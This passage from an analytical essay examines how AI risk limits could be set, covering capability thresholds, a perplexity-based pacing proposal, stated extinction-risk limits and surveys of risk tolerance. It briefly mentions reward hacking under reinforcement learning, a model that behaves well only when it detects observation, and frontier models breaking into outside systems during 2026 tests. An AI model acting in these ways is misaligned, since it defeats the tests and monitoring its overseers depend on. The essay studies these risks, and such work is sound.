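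How strict a limit is also depends on the period and the dangers it covers. Making a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit that counted only harm within 12 months of a model's release could miss the attack. A limit on one kind of danger should also be stricter than a limit on all of them combined. American regulators used to allow a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Similarly, a regulator that allowed 10 deaths from biological attacks would have to decide how many to allow from cyberattacks and loss of control.

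Koessler and colleagues don't want risk estimates to determine capability thresholds automatically. A company might keep a threshold that looked too loose if the capability had large benefits, or if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it also makes it easy for a company to set aside a result it dislikes. One of their suggestions would help with that. Passing a risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to stop the release.

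### What risk do the companies' thresholds imply?

The frameworks that the Forum surveyed in June 2025 have two steps. A company first assesses whether a model has reached a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it has, the company decides whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable. OpenAI's test was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic required a formal assessment of them. The second step is therefore a judgement about residual risk, although neither company put a number on it.

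In versions from the first half of 2025, three companies set these thresholds for help with weapons:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* asked whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
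- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* asked whether a model could significantly assist an attacker with few resources, and so substantially increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

A model that reached one of these levels needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. Companies often revise such documents, and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

None of the three thresholds implies a particular level of risk. Suppose that "significantly" means doubling an attacker's chance of success, and that a successful attack again kills 10,000 people. If 2 groups a year try and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, doubling that chance adds 0.2 expected deaths a year. If 200 groups try and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it adds 2,000. Both cases fit the same wording, though the added risk is 10,000 times greater in the second.

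The thresholds are specific in some respects. Google DeepMind's mentions mass casualties, which roughly indicates severity. OpenAI's uses the tools of 2021 as its comparison, so it doesn't rise as other models improve, and Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023 for its first assessment of a model. But all three companies allowed for competitors having weaker safeguards, and none stated how many attackers it assumed or how likely they were to succeed.

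### What a capability test leaves out

The strongest practical argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model's abilities before releasing it. Nobody can observe in advance how many attacks the model would cause, and past incidents provide little evidence for an estimate. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, but a developer estimating the risk alone would have to guess about attackers and weak points in society's defences, because governments hold that intelligence.

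The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm, and risk, which is closely connected to harm but hard to measure. It thinks outcome-based thresholds may be another good compromise, and that risk thresholds could become a more direct basis for decisions if estimates improve. The Forum's members already used capability thresholds, so its support for them is unsurprising, but Koessler and colleagues, who worked at an independent research centre, also recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now.

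Critics reply that a capability is dangerous only in certain conditions. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds often leave out the threat landscape, meaning who might attack and with what resources. It is hard to judge how strong a safeguard needs to be without a specific scenario. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in capability tests at all.

Risk depends as much on defences as on attackers. If the country in the example stockpiled vaccines and cut deaths from an attack from 10,000 to 1,000, a model's help with failed experiments would add only 2 expected deaths a year. A developer that kept its old threshold would restrict a useful ability for little reason. If defences got worse, the same threshold would be too loose.

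Thresholds for different dangers may also be inconsistent. A company could, without anyone noticing, set its biology threshold where a model adds 1 expected death a year and its hacking threshold where a model adds 100. Expressing both in expected deaths would reveal the difference and show where another safeguard would do the most good.

Capability tests are uncertain as well, though less so than risk estimates, because testers can miss a dangerous ability that a model has.

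On balance, capabilities are a better trigger than estimated risk, but only if somebody has estimated the risk that each trigger allows and revises the estimate when attackers or defences change. Koessler and colleagues' procedure still depends on uncertain numbers, but it lets people argue about them in advance instead of in the last weeks before a launch. People also disagree about whether such numbers are good enough to serve as binding limits.

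### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't depend on any particular dangerous ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every fragment that might come next, a fragment being a word or part of one. Its loss on the fragment that really does come next is:

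loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to that fragment)

A probability of 50 per cent for the correct next fragment gives a loss of 0.69, and 90 per cent gives 0.11. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss over a long text, so lower is better for both. OpenAI measures both on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which means that predicting the next fragment became about as uncertain as choosing between 2.1 equally likely options.

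Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

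Like a compute threshold, perplexity measures general progress rather than a specific danger. It has an important advantage over compute because it also reflects better training methods, which lower a model's loss without more computation. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He said that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers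 reward a model for outputs that score well.

The evidence for the first drawback is strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports that o3 scored higher on an index of capability (149 against 127), largely because of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures also show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so a limit would have more effect now.

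A limit on pretraining could make models less safe. Companies that reached it could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained to get high scores may do so in ways its developers did not intend. Companies could also look for better training methods while the limit was in place, and then advance faster once it was lifted.

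Companies' scores are also hard to compare because each company tests on its own code and divides text into fragments differently. Testing every model on the same text and calculating loss per character would solve much of this problem, though someone would have to keep the text out of every company's training data. Mowshowitz considers the measure useful even without comparable scores, because the trend within one company's models shows how fast that company is progressing.

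*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be a poor basis for choosing between models. This matters less for OpenAI's proposal, which uses perplexity to track broad progress over several generations of models.

A greater difficulty is knowing which loss is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could connect a loss of 0.76 with solving open problems only after its models had solved some. Koessler and colleagues' procedure would need that connection in advance, because nobody can use a risk model to estimate the expected deaths from an AI with a loss of 0.70 without knowing what that AI could do.

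Supporters could answer that the proposal is meant for cases where nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do, and that it is reasonable then to require good monitoring before building it. This is a good argument for pausing at regular intervals, and perplexity may be a convenient way to space the pauses. But it does not show that the risk at any pause is acceptable, and a model could need safeguards against biological or cyber misuse long before it reached the next limit.

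Another proposal would close the gap left by reinforcement learning. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the total computing power a company spends on improving its models' capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let a company evade the limit by relabeling its work. The limit would control the speed of progress, but regulators would still need capability tests to tell when a particular model had become dangerous.

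Either kind of limit would need outside checks, because otherwise each company would judge its own compliance on code that nobody else can see. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of independent evaluators working inside the companies, an idea that neither of OpenAI's essays mentions.

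## How much catastrophic risk from AI have people said they would allow?

Many prominent people have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, but very few have said how high it could be before developers should stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same article gives estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20 per cent from Elon Musk. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists experts' guesses from zero to almost 100 per cent, and puts Hinton's at about 50. It also reports that in March 2026 users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent.

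All of these are beliefs about the danger, and they don't show how much risk a person would accept. One person may put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and find that outrageous, while another puts it at 10 per cent and thinks the benefits are worth it. Saeri and colleagues likewise asked their 272 experts what they expected and did not ask what they would permit.

A developer's decision to keep building AI doesn't show how much risk it finds acceptable either. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent. His company still builds frontier models, but that doesn't prove he finds 25 per cent acceptable. The same interview describes another, unnamed chief executive who fears a disaster but expects rivals to replace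 any company that slows down. Executives who think this way are choosing among the options they think they have, and may believe that their own company adds little to the danger.

### The few explicit limits

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is unusual in stating a limit that specifies a harm, a probability and a time period. The research organisation SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues assessed company frameworks, wants developers to state limits of this kind. The companies have mostly described harms without giving probabilities.

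| Source | Harm | Highest probability allowed | Period | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2025 | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | One year | Extinction should be rarer than a nuclear meltdown |
| Jones, 2023 | Human extinction | 1.9 to 7.1 per cent | One decision, so no fair yearly figure | Economic model of higher consumption (γ of 2 or 3), not offered as policy |
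| SaferAI | Any severe harm | A number for each company to choose | Not specified | Outsiders could challenge a stated limit |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | None (qualitative) | – | Concentrates attention on the worst harms |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None (qualitative) | – | Covers deliberate misuse only |
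| Meta, 2025 | Listed outcomes, such as fraud on a huge scale | None (qualitative) | – | Development stops if a model could "uniquely enable" an attack scenario |

Russell told Whitworth that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be 10 to 100 times smaller, or between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million a year. With 8 billion people alive, that means 8 to 80 expected deaths a year. Even the higher limit is 300 times lower than the three in a million chance that Compton reportedly allowed for a single bomb test.

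The nuclear comparison is weak because the American target for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, which is 1,000 times looser than Russell's figure. Applying his reasoning to that target would allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. A column in The New World repeats his argument with a meltdown risk of 1 in a million but keeps the extinction limit at 1 in 100 million, which it compares to the risk from an asteroid. The asteroid comparison is probably the better way to understand the limit, because Kent's estimate of the natural risk from asteroids covers exactly the same range. Russell's limit therefore amounts to the "asteroid test" from the collider debate, and Kent's objection to that test applies here too. The limit is still defensible as a round number for people who think AI should not noticeably add to humanity's natural risk of extinction.

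Russell also said that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Multiplying either figure by the matching limit gives the risk he had in mind:

100,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/1,000 a year

That is roughly a 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century. A 10 per cent chance within one decade, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, is about ten times worse:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1 in 95 a year

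Spreading a risk evenly like this is only a rough guide, because most of the danger could come in the few years around the first superintelligent system. These estimates are also mainly about future systems, so they do not show that today's models exceed the limit by that much.

Only people who consider extinction from AI practically impossible could approve the technology under Russell's rule. The Metaculus figure of 3 per cent by 2100 averages about 1 in 2,400 a year, some 40,000 times his looser limit. Even if those forecasters exaggerate the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be 40 times the limit. According to The New World, Russell would also make developers prove before release that they meet the limit. NDTV reports that he has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would add limits for smaller disasters.

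SaferAI argues that AI developers should state how much risk they accept, but it proposes no limit of its own, so a company could follow its advice and still choose a very lax one. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a typical argument about whether the safeguards for one of Anthropic's capability levels are good enough. One person fears an attack that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at 5 per cent and accepts it, because holding back seems at least as risky. They actually disagree about whether at least 50,000 expected deaths are acceptable. SaferAI suspects that some developers already make such estimates privately and don't publish them because "numbers seem unserious".

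### How clearly companies state their tolerance

Stelling and colleagues scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, based on how fully its published framework covered it. A bare mention earned 10 per cent, and covering the criterion in moderate detail earned 50 per cent. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion first, two others checked the results for consistency, and the team then weighted the criteria by importance.

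Meta scored 22 per cent for defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16 per cent and xAI, Musk's AI company, 13 per cent. The other nine companies all scored below 10 per cent. Most of the companies described in words what they wanted to prevent, and Meta earned 75 per cent for this because it listed catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk. But no company stated the probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. Almost none explained how it had chosen its limits, and none described asking the public. Google DeepMind expressly declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it considered those thresholds exploratory.

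xAI did publish some numbers. A comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, lists two of them from August 2025. The company's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are easy to check, but neither is a limit on risk. At a rate of exactly 1 in 20, if each attempt were independent, somebody who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer:

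1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The resulting harm depends on who is asking and what else they need, but xAI did not tie either number to a threat scenario. In the same comparison, Anthropic says it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons, and three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) have no public framework.

Stelling and colleagues' scores measure how clearly a company states its risk tolerance, not how strict that tolerance is. A company that openly accepted a 10 per cent yearly chance of killing a million people could score better than a cautious company that gave no figure. They also graded companies against SaferAI's framework, which they call an aspirational benchmark, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its policy. These are reasons not to treat the scores as a safety ranking, but they don't undermine the finding that no company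 named an acceptable probability, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

The scores are for the policies as they stood in 2025. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how well a model predicts text, which would not provide the missing probability.

### What Australians said when asked

Researchers in Australia have put the question of tolerance directly to the public. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which covered 933 Australians. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel gives these results:

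- 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The last answer conflicts sharply with the models of economists and philosophers. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years of life would justify up to a 33 per cent chance that everyone dies. Half of these Australians refused a risk about one-thirtieth as large, even when the benefits included a solution to climate change. They may have cared about their children and strangers as well as themselves, or disliked gambling with lives.

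But the survey does not establish 1 per cent as the public's limit. About half the sample did not reject the bargain, and with 933 people the margin of error is around 3 percentage points even for a perfectly random sample, so it is unclear which side had a majority among the public. The question, as Noetel reports it, also gives no period, so the risk cannot be fairly converted to a yearly figure. The 80 per cent who favoured a delay chose the smaller of two risks, which does not mean they considered a 0.5 per cent risk acceptable.

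People can demand high standards without expecting a disaster. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports an October 2025 poll in which only one in four Australians believed that AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. This result is hard to interpret, since some people may have said no because they thought the risk was small, and others because they thought there was none.

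### How the question affects the answer

The answer options can change a poll's result a great deal. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll of 2,010 Australians for an AI safety campaign, in which the most popular choice was a balance between innovation and safety. When the pollsters removed that option, 69 per cent chose strict rules. SARA also offered no middle option when it asked whether people worried more about too little regulation or too much, and 74 per cent said too little, though some of them might have preferred a middle answer.

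Describing the same outcome differently can also reverse people's preferences. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When it was described as 400 people dying, 22 per cent chose it. The Australian question about delay mentions a tenfold fall in risk, and support could have been lower if people had first read about patients who might die waiting for new medicines.

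Survey answers about small probabilities are also hard to interpret, because 0.5 per cent and 0.005 per cent both sound tiny. If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves 360 million lives in expectation, while cutting it from 0.05 per cent to 0.005 per cent saves 3.6 million. Both are tenfold reductions, and many people might support a ten-year delay equally in either case. Researchers could test this by giving different groups different figures. If support stayed at 80 per cent in every group, the answers would reflect a general wish for caution rather than a considered judgement about how long a delay each reduction in risk is worth.

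*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists several difficulties particular to thinking about extinction, including people's tendency to avoid thoughts of death and to underestimate exponential growth.

Surveys of this kind are therefore better evidence of which way people lean than of exactly how much risk they would accept. The Australians leaned towards caution on every question Noetel reports, whether it was about aviation as a standard, a delay, or accepting risk in return for large benefits. A government that wanted to accept a risk of several per cent for faster progress could not plausibly say that these people had agreed to it. But it would be a mistake to write a 1 per cent limit into law because half of a sample rejected a risk of that size.

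### Is AI really 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel concludes from the survey that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public expects, and compares this to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. The article does not show the calculation, but its figures allow a reconstruction. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times that is:

150 × 4,000 = 600,000 expected deaths a year

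Five crashes a day with about 330 people on each aircraft would kill the same number. Noetel's lowest estimate of the probability, from forecasters with good records, is a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year come to 45 million. For a 2 per cent chance to produce that expected toll, the catastrophe would have to kill:

45,000,000 ÷ 0.02 = 2.25 billion people

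Noetel also gives a ratio of 30,000 for AI experts. Combined with the highest of the forecasts, 12 per cent, that implies about 2.8 billion deaths. The comparison therefore seems to assume that a typical catastrophe would kill between 2 and 3 billion people, which the article never says. Other assumptions give very different ratios, even if the probability stays at 2 per cent:

| Average deaths in a catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Compared with aviation |
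|---|---|---|
| 562,500 | 150 | The same |
| 10 million | 2,700 | 18 times |
| 2.25 billion | 600,000 | 4,000 times |
| 8 billion | 2.1 million | 14,000 times |

So the direction of Noetel's claim holds for anyone who accepts a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than about 560,000 people, but the multiple of 4,000 is much less certain.

It also depends on comparing total deaths worldwide. At 600,000 deaths a year among 8 billion people, each person's risk is about 1 in 13,000 a year. The risk of death per flight is 1 in 30 million, so someone who takes four flights a year has a 1 in 7.5 million chance of dying in a crash that year. For that person, AI would be about 560 times as dangerous as flying. Someone who never flies has no aviation risk to compare.

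Noetel calls this the risk that Australians "currently face", but the forecasts run to 2100 and cover systems that nobody has built yet. People who asked for aviation-level safety may also have been thinking of a chatbot or a driverless car rather than a technology that could kill billions. But expected deaths could understate the public's objection, because people don't choose to take on AI risk the way airline passengers choose to fly.

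### What national security specialists said

Noetel compared the public's standard for acceptable risk with probabilities forecast by experts. A 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked the same people for both. Its report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, gives answers from 111 specialists, 47 per cent of whom had worked for the US defence department. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, meaning the deaths of at least 10 million people, and gave the chance they would consider acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit.

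The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports the most risk that respondents would accept to keep pushing for American leadership in AI. Somebody who fears a Chinese lead could accept more risk for that purpose than for better consumer products. The 61 per cent thought the danger had reached their limit for pursuing American leadership, a goal that many people in their profession value highly, but they did not necessarily want all development to stop.

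The result doesn't show what their limits were. The 61 per cent would include a specialist who expected a 20 per cent chance and allowed 10 per cent, as well as one who expected and allowed 0.1 per cent. Equal answers count as "at or above", and could be common if the specialists answered in round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10 per cent.

Only 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or more. If those who answered both questions were typical of all respondents, at least 21 per cent of them thought the chance was below 5 per cent and still considered it too high or only just acceptable. These people's limits must have been below 5 per cent. Even a 5 per cent limit would not be strict by industrial standards, because a 5 per cent chance by 2050 averages about 1 in 470 a year, more than ten times the frequency that HSE calls intolerable for an accident killing 50 people.

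The respondents were not a random sample of their profession. Nearly all had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey. They answered before several frontier models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure these incidents would have influenced the results. The incidents could have raised respondents' estimates of the danger without changing how much danger they would accept, so a repeat survey would be most useful if it published the two answers separately.

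## Should frontier AI have numerical limits when its risks are so uncertain?

A numerical limit on risk is useful only if people can tell whether an activity exceeds it. Experts' estimates of the risk from frontier AI vary so widely that the same limit could permit or forbid a model, depending on whose estimate a regulator used.

### How far apart the estimates are

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) to estimate the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

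Another question was about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Respondents considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
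| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of about 12, but governments could sometimes apply a limit without knowing how fast AI will progress. If they allowed a 0.01 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, both forecasts would exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, whether the risk was too high would depend entirely on the speed of progress.

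Evan Hubinger gives a much higher estimate, a chance of more than 10 per cent that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Even in the rapid scenario, a straight line between the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives only about 2 per cent by 2036, and that is for a catastrophe that most people could survive. Yet Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger also considered the risk from existing models "low". The two judgements are compatible because he fears future systems that could improve themselves. A regulator who shared his view could approve every current model and still want to stop a later one.

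Axios points out that a 10 per cent risk estimate from an AI researcher can reflect enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. An engineer who gives a pump a 10 per cent chance of failure has usually seen many pumps fail. A regulator can compare either figure with a limit, but new evidence could change the researcher's figure far more than the engineer's.

### Which estimate should meet the limit?

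Suppose that a regulator limits the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000. Analysts disagree about how much a new model would help attackers, so the regulator gives each view a weight according to how credible it seems. These figures are invented:

| View of the model | Weight | Yearly chance of the attack | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It barely helps attackers | 60% | 1 in 1 million | 0.0000006 |
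| It saves them some time | 30% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000003 |
| It removes one major obstacle | 8% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.000004 |
| It removes every major obstacle | 2% | 1 in 100 | 0.0002 |

The median estimate is 1 in a million, well below the limit. The mean is the sum of the last column, about 0.00021 or 1 in 4,800, which is twice the limit. Almost all of the mean comes from the view with only 2 per cent of the weight.

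The mean is the better estimate of the chance of the attack. Anyone who accepts these weights should expect 0.2 deaths a year from the release, whereas the median implies 0.001. The median would stay the same even if the most pessimistic analysts thought the attack was certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are medians, which is a reason for caution, because the mean of the same answers could be considerably higher.

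But the mean depends on a weight that nobody can justify precisely. If the regulator gave the most pessimistic view a weight of less than about 0.9 per cent, instead of 2 per cent, the release would pass.

A regulator could instead require an upper percentile to meet the limit, though here that may not be stricter than using the mean. The true chance has at most a 5 per cent probability of exceeding the 95th percentile, which is 1 in 20,000, so the release passes. The release fails if the regulator uses the 99th percentile, which is 1 in 100.

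A regulator could require the risk to meet the limit even under the worst credible risk model. Nobody would then have to weight the models, and the release would fail because its estimated risk under the worst one is 100 times the limit. However, somebody must decide which models are credible, and a single alarming one could block a valuable technology.

Koessler and colleagues describe this as a choice about how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a real danger. They favour a larger safety margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. That supports using the mean for damage a country could repair, and a high percentile or the worst credible model for mass death. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies often apply their capability thresholds without such a margin, even though a model may improve after testing and attackers may get around its safeguards.

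### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

All of these methods can fail if the analysts share a mistaken assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

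P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in a million

The result is 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The effect is large only when the original estimate is tiny. If the report's figure had been 10 per cent, the same possible flaw would hardly change the result.

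A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of biomedical papers suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

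The CERN group's safety argument in the collider debate had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, far above the risk it was meant to rule out. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. That evidence is weak, since nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the flaw after the collider had been running for five years. Their new bound on the risk, below one in a trillion a year, was still reassuring.

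*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped write a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. If there were even a 1 in a million chance that the physics was wrong, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it was, the probability would rise to 1 in 10¹².

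One objection is that a flaw in a risk assessment could just as easily mean the risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is almost zero, nearly any correction raises it. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain should lower the estimate.

Another objection is that no argument is perfect, so this method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Where a plausible mechanism exists, independent arguments for safety can reduce the chance of error. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million.

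Suppose an AI developer calculates a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of catastrophe. If reviewers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that its argument is flawed, and that a flaw would mean a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, they should put the risk at about 1 in 10,000. The developer could offer a second argument, for example that it monitors the model closely as well as testing it beforehand. But a model that behaves well only when it detects observation could make both arguments fail. To show compliance with a limit as low as Stuart Russell's 1 in 100 million a year, any developer would need several arguments that do not fail together.

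### The case for binding numbers

Koessler and colleagues argue that a numerical limit shows how much danger a company is accepting in exchange for a model's benefits, because the limit concerns the harm itself. They add that a developer that has already spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and that a limit set beforehand makes this harder.

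Expressing different dangers in expected deaths also helps a company divide its safety spending consistently between them. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could do this with risk estimates alone, but a limit gives it a reason to act on the estimates.

Finally, if the law sets only a limit on risk, developers can replace an old safeguard with a better one without waiting for new legislation.

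### Objections and replies

Many critics say nobody has the data to estimate these risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes gaps in the evidence as well as the difficulty of listing every way a general-purpose model could fail. Records of past cyberattacks often omit whether AI helped, and as more attackers use AI, researchers are losing the baseline of attacks without it.

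*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that imprecise and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had warned against launching, though they had no large statistical trials to support the warning. NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Likewise, doing nothing about AI is a decision that depends on some view of the risk. This argument is a convincing reason to make estimates, but it does not make them accurate enough to enforce a strict limit.

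Analysts also cannot estimate the probability of something they have not imagined. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and a separate group estimate their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. They accept that this cannot eliminate the problem.

False precision is another worry, because "1 in 43,000" looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. Analysts can give a range instead, but that may mislead too. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has four steps and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of completing each. The whole attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success if the steps are independent, but a 1 in 10 chance if one skill decides the outcome of all four.

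A Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event given its causes, can represent such connections. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to set measurable limits for cyberattacks. But the networks need many estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, can require 1,024 probabilities.

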